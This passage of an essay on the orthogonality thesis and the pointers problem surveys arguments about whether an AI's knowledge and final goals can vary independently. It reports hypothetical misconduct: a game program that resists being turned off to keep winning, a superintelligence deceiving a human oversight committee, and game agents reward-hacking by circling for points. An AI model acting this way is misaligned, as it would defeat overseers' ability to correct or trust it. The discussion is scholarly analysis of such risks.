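| Two weeks old, kept chilled | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Cut this morning, left in a hot van | 0.2 | Yes | No |

If the robot maximises the florist's estimate, it delivers the dyed bunch. In Wentworth's own example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. It learns to avoid worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but the person wanted to avoid the killings.

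Using the florist's world model doesn't help either. In that model, flowers that look good are usually fresh, so the robot would expect the dyed bunch to last. If the robot uses its own model, it has to decide what "fresh" refers to. It should deliver the bunch from the van if "fresh" means newly cut, or the chilled bunch if "fresh" means full of water. Even if the robot knows everything about all three bunches, it can't settle this from the florist's past choices, which fit both meanings equally well. An agent in an ontological crisis has a similar problem with its own old concepts.

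Sometimes nothing in the AI's model corresponds to what a person cares about. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. In other cases the thing exists, but the person will never be able to affect it, so their choices don't show how much they value it. De Font-Reaulx concludes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that an AI must predict most of what people value from a limited sample of what they do.

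Many concepts are easier to match. Wentworth points out that even an alien could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because studying one tree tells you something about the others. But a concept can be useful for prediction and still divide into two when knowledge improves. Armstrong studies how to extend concepts to unfamiliar situations, and the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) mentions "mass" after the discovery of special relativity. Physicists have defined two quantities, rest mass and relativistic mass, that both match Newton's mass at everyday speeds. At 87% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is about twice rest mass. Someone who asked before 1905 for as much mass as possible would not have specified which quantity they meant.

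If the three bunches were described to the florist, she would probably choose the chilled one, but a robot will act on her answer only if its goal already tells it to resolve doubts in the way she would want. Abram Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, notes that this instruction is a further problem. Yudkowsky had included a similar instruction in CEV, which lets the AI revise even the procedure for interpreting people's wishes if they would want that.

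Another proposal builds the correspondence into the goal. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* describes a formula that starts from mathematical models of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The formula gives each brain a rational utility function over the events that the person's concepts refer to, then combines these functions into one. For the florist, something in her brain would have to settle what "fresh" refers to in cases she has never considered, and her brain may contain no such thing. Combining the functions is also contentious. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley cites proofs by ethicists that seem to rule out any formula for the good of a whole population that fits all our strong moral intuitions.

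Wentworth called the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI. An August 2026 essay on the field's open problems still refers to it.

### Do people have definite values?

Even a perfect way of matching concepts would need definite values to match. Sotala argues that a utility function inferred from choices is a poor description of what people value. In one experiment, children could point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they would get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the tray of five and so received two. Someone who looked only at their choices would conclude that they preferred fewer treats. Adults also have conflicting desires. An addict, for example, may want a drug and also want not to want it. Wanting and liking rely on different processes in the brain.

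Sotala's other objection is that a list of preferences doesn't show how to extend them to new situations. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed that owners could not treat every passing flight as a trespass. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and everyone gained a new way to travel. An AI that knew only people's earlier preference for unlimited ownership, but not the reasons for it, could not have made that judgement.

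Sotala tentatively defines human values as concepts that cover situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person now values for their own sake. Feelings attached to the concepts record at least part of this value. If this is right, a pointer-based goal has something in the brain to refer to. But the feelings depend on circumstances. Rats short of salt come to like intensely salty tastes they normally dislike, and a frightened person may dread a street they usually enjoy. The designer therefore has to specify which of a person's states count, and at what time, because people's values change and an AI could influence the change. An AI whose goal refers to whatever people value in fifty years might do best by making them easy to please.

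Vague values still rule out many outcomes. Fred the hunter-gatherer doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but Yudkowsky is surely right that Fred would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips. Similarly, the florist's robot can reject flowers that are neither newly cut nor full of water without knowing exactly what she means by "fresh".

### Does a pointer join knowing and caring?

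People disagree about whether an agent with a pointer-based goal still has a separate final goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, sets out the case that it does, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, it must be judging that goal by some other standard, which was its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. On this view, the envelope AI always had one final goal, to do what the paper in the envelope describes, and everything it discovers about forests is about how to achieve that goal.

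Petersen rejects this sharp division between final goals and means. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because all the paper has gone into making clips. No programmer could answer every such question beforehand. He thinks an agent has to settle them by adjusting both its beliefs and its goals until they fit together. Its beliefs rule out some versions of the goal, such as making clips from a substance that does not exist, while its goal determines which facts are worth finding out. Petersen thinks Dewey's value learner reasons this way.

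The example of the florist's robot partly supports him. Until the robot decides what "fresh" means, it has no complete goal to pursue, and it can't decide without learning about flowers and about the florist. Its goals and beliefs therefore can't form independently, which is also true of other value learners. But wanting its beliefs and goals to fit together gives the robot no reason to consult the florist instead of a rival who wants her customers to receive dead flowers. A robot that served the rival would have to do the same kind of reasoning about what counts as dead.

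Petersen concedes that coherence alone may not make an agent ethical, and cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He argues that a superintelligence would also see that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, so it would cooperate with other people as it needs to cooperate with its own future selves. This would work for an agent that cares about its future selves for their own sake, but an agent that values them only for the paperclips they will make has no such concern to extend to other people.

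Bostrom considered a "Hail Mary" approach, in which an AI would adopt the values of another superintelligence elsewhere in the universe instead of human values. Such an AI could learn as much about human values as one whose goal referred to them, but it would have no reason to act on them unless the distant superintelligence did. World knowledge and final goals therefore still seem to combine freely, even when the goal is only a reference to another agent's values.

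That reference may be short, but to write it the designer must make several choices that knowledge of the world does not settle. Suppose two designers start with the same data about the same person. One defines U as what she would report after a year alone, and the other as what she would report after a century in good company. Each AI could work out both reports, but if the reports differed, the two AIs would pursue different things.

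## The argument that any intelligence can have any goal, from 2012

An AI with a pointer-based goal serves human values only if its designer made the goal refer to them. Writers on AI risk used the formal models to argue against the common hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it, whatever goal its designer wrote. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence might make an AI kind: it might benefit from kindness, have a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that these were insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately designed the AI for them. They used AIXI as their general model of intelligent behaviour.

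### Bostrom's thesis

In 2012, Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal, or at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.

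Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His main reason for the thesis was that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. This argument describes in words the formal model in which world knowledge and final goals are separate inputs.

He also appealed to the variety of possible minds. An intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, because it would also have evolved, but an AI might care about none of these. This argument is weak on its own because, as Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* points out, a sceptic could say that the variety of possible minds equally supports the existence of minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind would keep making mistakes, so a defender of the thesis has to show that wanting paperclips would not impair a mind in a similar way.

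Bostrom qualified the thesis by noting that a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and that an agent may need some intelligence before we can say it has a goal at all. He also wrote in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that anyone would find it easy to give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choice.

### If Hume was wrong

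Bostrom thought the Humean theory of motivation would support his thesis. According to that theory, belief alone never motivates, so no discovery can by itself give an agent a new goal. But he offered three reasons why the thesis could hold even if the theory is false.

One reply is that a strong enough desire could outweigh any motivation that beliefs produce. Suppose that understanding suffering gives a machine a desire of strength 5 to prevent it, but the machine also has a desire of strength 50 to count sand. It will count sand even when counting causes suffering. But it will also prevent suffering whenever that doesn't interfere with counting, so counting can't be its only final goal. The reply therefore supports a claim about what agents might do better than it supports the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal.

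Bostrom also suggested that even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an extremely intelligent agent might plan perfectly yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This defends the thesis but gives up the stronger view that an agent could know everything and value anything, because the agent in Bostrom's reply doesn't know some moral truths.

Finally, it may be possible to build a system that has nothing like human beliefs or desires but still pursues any given goal effectively. However, models that represent an agent by its beliefs and goals are not evidence for this.

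### Armstrong's argument from AIXI

Armstrong defended the thesis in more detail in 2013, but conceded that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. He therefore excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. He also set aside whether intelligence and goals vary freely as an agent develops. His remaining claim was that a highly intelligent agent could exist with more or less any other final goal.

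He then argued that any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that rewards the agent for achieving it. AIXI is the best possible maximiser of reward, and AIXItl and Gödel machines approximate it with finite computing power. All of them, he wrote, "work for whatever reward signal plugged into them", so every measurable goal has an ideal agent to pursue it.

Much of the argument depends on the word "measurable". Armstrong acknowledges in a footnote that measuring a goal raises the symbol-grounding problem of how symbols inside a program come to refer to things outside it, but he sets this aside. Even with a good measure, a different reward signal changes only what AIXI has to learn, because its final goal is always reward.

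Arbital concedes that AIXItl can care only about functions of its sense data, and would be hard to adapt to a goal such as creating enormous diamonds. It replies that the thesis requires only that each goal have at least one suitable design, not that every design suit every goal. That is fair, but AIXI still provides no example of an agent that wants diamonds. A Gödel machine might be one, since its programmer can choose any utility function she can state formally, but she would first have to define a diamond formally.

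Armstrong also recognised that AIXI can't exist and that its computable relatives need absurd amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky (2015) defends reasoning from AIXI anyway, comparing it to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but which people have to understand before anything more complicated. Armstrong instead argued from the ideal agent to a real one by imagining a super-agent like AIXI whose task is to design a machine that could exist in our world and would accomplish the super-agent's goal. If the super-agent can succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the super-agent itself isn't.

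But a machine can be very good at achieving its designer's goal without having that goal itself. Sorg's simulated bird ate far more worms when its reward also included a bonus for trying neglected actions. A super-agent that wanted worms eaten, and had to work with a bird with the same limitations, would therefore give the bird a different final goal from its own. Bostrom's thesis is about final goals, but Armstrong's informal definition of a goal doesn't distinguish an agent's final goal from the outcome it reliably achieves. He counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a bird that reliably eats worms has the goal of eating them, whatever its reward.

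Armstrong also listed what anyone who denies the thesis must believe about at least one goal. They would have to believe that a human society with vast resources and a million years could not build an efficient machine with that goal, even under threat of destruction, and that no training or evolutionary process could produce one. These claims sound extraordinary if the goal is something trivial, such as a wet parcel. As he says, though, they all follow from the claim that no such machine can exist, so they show how strong that claim is but add no evidence against it.

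### Goals without a separate utility function

Armstrong called the thesis "trivially true" for an AI whose designer writes a utility function into its program, because the designer could have written any other function instead. He knew that this would not cover neural networks, evolved programs or people, which have no clear and separate utility function, so he did not rely on one in the rest of the paper.

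He started from human motives, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers and conceptual artists. He reasoned that if programmers can build a human-level AI, they can probably build one with any goal that some human has had, for instance by copying that person's brain. They could then use rewards to push the goal to extremes.

Another suggestion was to put a threat inside the program. One part checks progress towards a goal and erases the other part if progress stops. The other part is intelligent and aims only to survive, so the program as a whole works towards the goal. We have to treat the two parts as one agent, because the intelligent part pursues the goal only as a means to survive. The intelligent part must also be unable to deceive the part that checks. Armstrong admits that a similar scheme, in which a committee of human-level AIs oversees a superintelligence, would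 fail if the superintelligence could trick any such committee.

His best argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent machine that answers questions about the world. A delivery robot whose goal is to keep its parcel dry could ask the oracle for the driest route, and a robot whose goal is to soak its parcel could ask for the wettest. Each robot together with the oracle forms a highly intelligent agent, and the two agents have opposite goals. Anyone who denies the thesis would have to hold that nobody can build such an oracle.

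This is the two-input model again, in which the oracle supplies the world model and the robot supplies the goal. It assumes that good predictions are useful to agents whatever they want, as ordinary weather forecasts are. It also assumes that someone could build a superintelligent predictor without giving it goals that interfere with its answers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* suggests the objection that evolved intelligence, at least, learns what its values make it need to learn.

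Armstrong was more confident that superintelligent machines would not all converge on a few goals than that people could build one with any goal. For the convergence claim to be true, the machines would have to converge even if their designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. He found it more plausible that some kinds of goals are possible in theory but can't be produced by any process people could use to build a superintelligence.

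### Which independence does the thesis need?

The thesis claims free combination, with intelligence in place of beliefs. The other three senses of independence bear on it less directly.

| Sense | Does the thesis require it? | What the models show |
|---|---|---|
| Separate terms | No. A copied brain could have a goal without a line of code for it. | True if the designer writes in a utility function. AIXI learns what earns reward as a fact about its environment. |
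| Free combination | Yes | True of the goals a model can express, apart from those that give no finite value or no best policy. |
| Independent formation | No, unless some abilities can develop only in agents with certain goals. | False of AIXI, which explores only to gain reward. |
| Recoverability | No | False without further assumptions. |

When a model has separate terms for knowledge and goals, it is easy to see that any knowledge can be combined with any goal. Armstrong's argument is therefore strongest for machines whose utility function can be replaced, and it needs extra premises for other machines. He concluded that nobody can infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, so people have to find out directly what the goals are. His later work with Mindermann implies that watching the machine's behaviour will not be enough, which affects this advice but doesn't threaten his thesis.

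### Possible, likely and cheap

Suppose companies have built 1,000 highly intelligent delivery robots, and 999 want dry parcels because customers do. The other one wants wet parcels, which is enough to show that high intelligence can go with that goal. But if half of all less intelligent robots want wet parcels, we can learn a lot from a robot's intelligence about what it probably wants. So there can be a strong statistical relationship between intelligence and goals even if any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.

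*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI often slide from the claim about possibility to claims about probability. In its author's small poll, 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis implied no relationship between intelligence and goals, or an extremely weak one. In another poll, with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The essay partly blames Armstrong, who moves from saying that agents with almost any goal "can exist" to saying that intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals. Readers can easily take the second phrase to mean that all goals are about equally likely. The essay also notes that Bostrom himself expected some goals to be easier to build into a machine than others, with counting sand easier than human values.

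A claim about what is possible can still be useful. A comment on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* recalls that a surprising number of people once thought a smarter AI would necessarily be good unless someone programmed it not to be. One possible exception is enough to refute that view. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) relies on a similarly modest reading, that training a very capable system does not guarantee it will have any particular final goal. To estimate how dangerous such a system would be, we need evidence about how people will actually train it.

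The thesis also leaves open how hard a given pairing of intelligence and goal would be to create. Arbital separates a weak form, in which some agent with the goal could exist, from a strong form, in which having the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. Arbital argues for the strong form by supposing that aliens pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to do at least as well. It would study physics if that helped it make paperclips, without needing curiosity as a separate goal.

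This is convincing for an agent that can work out in advance what is worth studying. But the people in the example grew up curious and learned most of what they know before any alien made an offer. Agents that can't plan that far ahead, like Sorg's bird, may need a separate reward for exploring. In a discussion on the Arbital page, Christiano called 99% confidence in the strong form much too high, even for a version that required a paperclip maximiser to be only half as efficient as other agents, though he still thought it very likely. He could imagine powerful machines reliably keeping only goals about their own sense data, because nobody can properly supervise training for other goals. In that case, human values would be more likely to be lost than the goal of making paperclips.

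Engineers have a more ordinary reason to doubt that knowledge and goals can be separated without drawbacks. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes AIXI as a modular design, in which any planner can work with any utility function as long as their inputs and outputs match. *Orthogonality is expensive* replies that full generality takes too many resources to be practical, so real systems will give up some of it. A robot whose goal is always to keep parcels dry can memorise which streets flood, while one that has to be ready for any goal can't prepare as thoroughly. Changing the specialist's utility function would therefore not make it an equally good specialist in something else, although someone could still build a specialist for any goal.

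### Is the thesis true by definition?

Defining intelligence as skill at achieving goals doesn't make the thesis true by definition, though a critic might say it does and that Bostrom has assumed what he set out to prove. The definition doesn't mention particular goals, but that doesn't guarantee that a highly intelligent agent could have any goal. Similarly, we can define strength as the weight an animal can lift, without mentioning its size, but it doesn't follow that a mouse could be as strong as a horse. Arbital describes how the strong form of the thesis could be false. A paperclip maximiser might need a mental blind spot to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot might make it worse at everything else.

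The charge of circularity is stronger against using the formal models as evidence. The formula for expected utility accepts any utility function because it was defined that way. It shows that the idea of a brilliant planner with an odd goal is consistent, at least for an agent with enough computing power, but not that minds made in other ways have a goal that can be replaced as easily.

Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly because skill at planning is what matters for predicting what an agent will do. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning. Arbital similarly says that a machine able to surround a star with equipment to capture its energy would be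 no less powerful if we refused to call it intelligent.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis on Bostrom's definition but object to how people use it. They reconstruct the usual argument for catastrophe as two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They hold that the first premise needs general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone else has set. If so, the premises use "intelligence" in two different senses, and the conclusion does not follow from them.

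Müller and Cannon use the example of a program that plays chess or Go. Existing programs play far better than any human and threaten nobody, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. In the frightening stories, the program works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, so it starts to take its power supply into account. Müller and Cannon reply that a program able to look that far beyond the game should also be able to ask whether winning matters. They list thoughts that such a program can supposedly have, such as robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and others that it supposedly can't, such as that some things are more important than winning at Go, but the division looks arbitrary.

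In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that a superintelligent program could consider every thought on the list. It might reject some of them as false, as it would any other false claim. One thought on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer games won, the thought is false, because the number of games won is one of the things held equal. If it means less happiness in the world, the program can agree that the thought is true and still have no reason to care.

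This seems to be the right answer for an agent that maximises a fixed utility function. Such an agent can think about anything, but a thought affects its choices only by changing how much utility it expects. The answer is less secure for other agents, as Häggström admits. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström replied that if it switched for that reason, paperclips had never been its final goal. He later conceded that this reply has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

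Müller and Cannon point out that AIXI cannot revise its reward function, so it isn't evidence of what a machine free to revise its goals would do. Everitt's realistic agent is better evidence because it can choose a new utility function. It normally keeps the one it has, but the equally skilled hedonistic agent switches to a new one if that would give it a higher score.

Häggström thinks his argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any that did would act on them. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, he pictures an AI's goal as a point that may move as the AI reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the thesis is right, but would always end at the same place if the three moral claims are right. There could also be a limited number of resting places, in which case designers would have to choose a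 starting goal that leads to a good one.

### Knowing what is right without caring

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the thesis against the view that moral ability comes with intelligence. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, partly on the basis of psychological research on psychopaths. Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It would then normally have no reason to change its behavior because of those papers.

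Some philosophers would say this is impossible. According to moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. If both views are right and a superintelligence would know the moral truths, it seems it would have to be moral.

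Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they say that when the professor calls something wrong, the professor either is not sincerely making a moral judgement or lacks the concept. They can likewise accept that a machine might say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, while denying that it made a genuine moral judgement. This is a good defence of Bostrom's thesis. But if the machine really does lack a moral concept, it does not know everything, so the stronger view about knowledge remains in dispute.

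Dung thinks that to refute the thesis, someone would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has certain final goals. He thinks reinforcement learning gives some evidence against this. Engineers can train a system to do well by almost any reward function if rewards are not too rare. Game-playing programs, for example, have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as their designers intended. These systems learned fairly narrow skills, and Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn to handle the full range of real-world tasks under any reward function or only under some.

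## Limited agents whose goals decide what they learn, from 2020

AIXI has unlimited memory and computing power, so its goal affects what it explores but not how much it can remember or work out. A real machine has to leave most of the world out of its world model. If its goal determines what it leaves out, independent formation fails to a greater extent than it does for AIXI. Free combination could fail too, if only agents with certain goals can have some kinds of knowledge.

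### What a fact is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with consistent beliefs never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. An agent that looks can still make the choice it would have made without looking, so its expected utility can't fall, and it rises if there is any chance that the evidence will change that choice.

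How much an agent gains from learning a fact depends on its goal. A weather forecast can help a delivery robot that wants a dry parcel and be worthless to one that wants speed, while the reverse can be true of news about a street market. Suppose rain and the market each have a 50% chance of occurring, independently of each other. The covered arcade always scores 8 for dryness and 7 for speed. The open street scores 10 for dryness in fine weather and 0 in rain. For speed, it scores 10 when there is no market and 2 when the market blocks it.

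With no information, both robots take the arcade. If the first robot knew the weather, it would average ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9 instead of 8. If the second knew about the market, it would average ½ × 7 + ½ × 10 = 8.5 instead of 7.

| Fact | Worth to the robot that wants dryness | Worth to the robot that wants speed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is raining | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the market is on | 0 | 1.5 |

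Neither robot would lose anything by learning both facts for free. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, such as a robot that puts the chance of rain somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

### Attention at a price

Getting information usually takes some effort, and even reading a forecast takes attention. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) modelled people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. Capacity is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If each robot can take in one bit per trip, the first will check the weather and the second will check for the market. After a year, the first robot may have an excellent record of the weather but no idea how often the market is held, even though it has often passed through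 the market.

*Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) restates the limit as a penalty per bit of information, equal to what the same attention would be worth in other tasks. At a penalty of 1.2, the second robot still checks for the market, but the first stops checking the weather and takes the arcade every day. The paper also shows that under such a penalty an agent's best choices are partly random, so it may act differently on two identical days.

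An agent's goal can affect the form of its uncertainty as well as what the agent is uncertain about. In *Rational Inattention*, Sims considers someone who has to decide how much to save but can learn only a limited amount about their own wealth. He derives the best distribution of their remaining uncertainty for each of two utility functions. Two people with the same starting beliefs and capacity to learn but different goals can therefore end up with different beliefs, even though neither believes something because they would like it to be true.

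### Models that are right about what matters

Sims's agents choose what to observe. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) asked what a limited agent should store in its world model. Designers usually train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then use it for planning. Grimm and colleagues argued that designers should train the model for its intended use from the start.

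They begin with a set of policies and a set of value functions, each of which gives every state a number. Two models are value equivalent if, for every policy π and value function v in those sets, and every starting state, they agree on

E[r + γ × v(s′)]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount rate, and E is the average the model predicts when the agent follows π. If a planner uses its model only to calculate these numbers, swapping one model for the other doesn't change its plans.

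Suppose a robot can throw a parcel over a gate. The parcel may land on the porch, under a hedge or in the pond. A simplified model leaves out the hedge and counts parcels that land there as landing on the porch.

| Landing place | True probability | Simplified model | Value for dryness | Value for being easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porch | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Hedge | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
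| Pond | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The throw is worth 8 for dryness in both models, so a robot that cares only about dryness loses nothing by believing the simplified model, even though it is false. For a robot that wants the parcel to be easy to find, the throw's true value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2, but the simplified model still gives 8. If ringing the bell and waiting were worth 7, a robot using the simplified model would wrongly throw the parcel.

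A model that has to be right about both goals can use only one pair of porch and hedge probabilities. Dryness requires them to add up to 0.8, and the second goal then requires them to be 0.5 and 0.3. Grimm and colleagues proved in general that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true one is left, or none if the agent cannot represent the true one.

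They also compared the two ways of training a model on simple tasks, such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The models trained for value generally led to better policies, especially when the models had very little capacity.

Grimm and colleagues saw the same principle in MuZero, a program DeepMind had already built to learn board games and video games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), MuZero's model learned to predict rewards, values and the moves its search would favour, but did not have to reconstruct the program's future observations. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues showed in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) that this type of training does not always recover the correct values, and they proposed corrections.

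Some agents have too little capacity even for a value-equivalent model. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) describes an agent acting in many small environments at once, where the maximum reward is 1 in the first, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. Under a standard learning method, the agent would try to master all of them. The paper's algorithm looks for the simplest model that keeps losses within a chosen limit, or the best model that fits the agent's capacity, so the agent can ignore environments that offer almost no reward.

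### What a task leaves in memory

Recent agents built on language models are similarly selective. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes learned programs that turn an agent's long text record into a few variables and discard the rest. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the program for moving objects records where the agent is, which containers it has searched and what it is carrying. Programs for other chores record whether things are clean or what temperature they are.

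Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, take this as a reason to reject the usual division between facts and values. In Savage's theory and in reinforcement learning, the modeller describes the states first and then attaches values to them. Amir and colleagues argue that an agent's goal determines what its states are. Someone walking to the park can treat all routes alike, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish routes that pass a café from those that don't. They borrow the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group objects under a concept because the objects serve the same purpose.

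Their model separates world knowledge from goals more than this suggests. It gives the agent probabilities for its experiences under each policy, and a separate ranking of those probability distributions. They also assume that the agent's model of its environment stays fixed, and do not address how the agent learned it. So the goal determines how the agent groups its experiences, but not how likely those experiences are.

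Ignoring distinctions also makes it harder to change goals. A walker who never noticed the cafés has to learn where they are before going for coffee. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) calls this selective neglect "deliberate ignorance" and explores ways to balance it against flexibility.

### What a competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* identifies pressure in the opposite direction. Its main theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A user can give it any goal that is a sequence of at most n steps, such as "reach the depot, then eventually reach the house", or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible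 chance.

If the agent is that competent, an observer can use its choices to estimate the true probability P of any result of any action, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a result with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.01, the error is at most about 0.10 when n is 50 and about 0.01 when n is 5,000.

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, to find out how often a sticky door opens, an observer could tell a robot to try it many times and succeed either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one alternative. A competent robot picks the more likely one, so the value of r at which it switches indicates how often the door opens. Savage also inferred probabilities from choices of this kind, but his theorem recovers only what a consistent agent believes, which may be false. In this proof, the agent's success guarantees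 that the inferred probabilities are close to the true ones.

Even with this guarantee, an imperfect agent may know almost nothing about very rare events. If an agent is perfect only at goals one step ahead, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random.

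*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea to a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The 2025 paper objects that their "model" could be a policy that takes the same action in every state, which hardly counts as knowledge of the system.

The new theorem's standard of competence is very demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that an imperfect agent that responds only to its current state will fall below any fixed standard on some long enough goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition between states at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends on that transition. For a certified transition with the same figures as before (P = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and n = 50), their bound on the error is about 0.013 instead of 0.10. The bound does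 not cover transitions that the agent's goals do not test. For example, an online shopping agent must know what happens at the checkout but can be badly wrong about pages it never needs.

This fits well with value equivalence. Each additional goal requires the model to be right about something else, as happened when the thrown parcel also had to be easy to find. An agent with a narrow goal can manage with a false or partial model, while agents that are competent at many goals tend towards the same true one.

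But being able to achieve a goal is different from wanting it. The agent in the theorem takes its goal from a user, as STRIPS does, and according to the paper, an accurate world model can be used to plan for any well-defined objective. Two such agents could have the same knowledge and work towards opposite goals, so the theorem supports the view that knowledge and goals can be freely combined in agents of this kind.

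### Can an agent find what is relevant without values?

Grimm and colleagues treat leaving things out as a way to use limited capacity well. Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no real agent could think without leaving things out. He imagines an agent that builds a neutral model of its surroundings and then checks every course of action against its goal. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, it would have to check 30^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside a game, there is no limit to what might happen next. Heylighen calls this the frame problem, using the term more broadly than for the problem the designers of STRIPS faced.

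Heylighen argues that living things avoid the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts are relevant to an action, because their values filter what they perceive. An animal that tastes something bitter both dislikes it and predicts that it is poisonous. In his view, language models learn human knowledge and human values from the same texts, so they go straight to steps that are plausible and acceptable. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them, and that separating intelligence from values would expose any real system to the frame problem. A paperclip maximiser that tried to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds. It would then have to notice that replacing wood with metal to stop the termites makes rust more likely.

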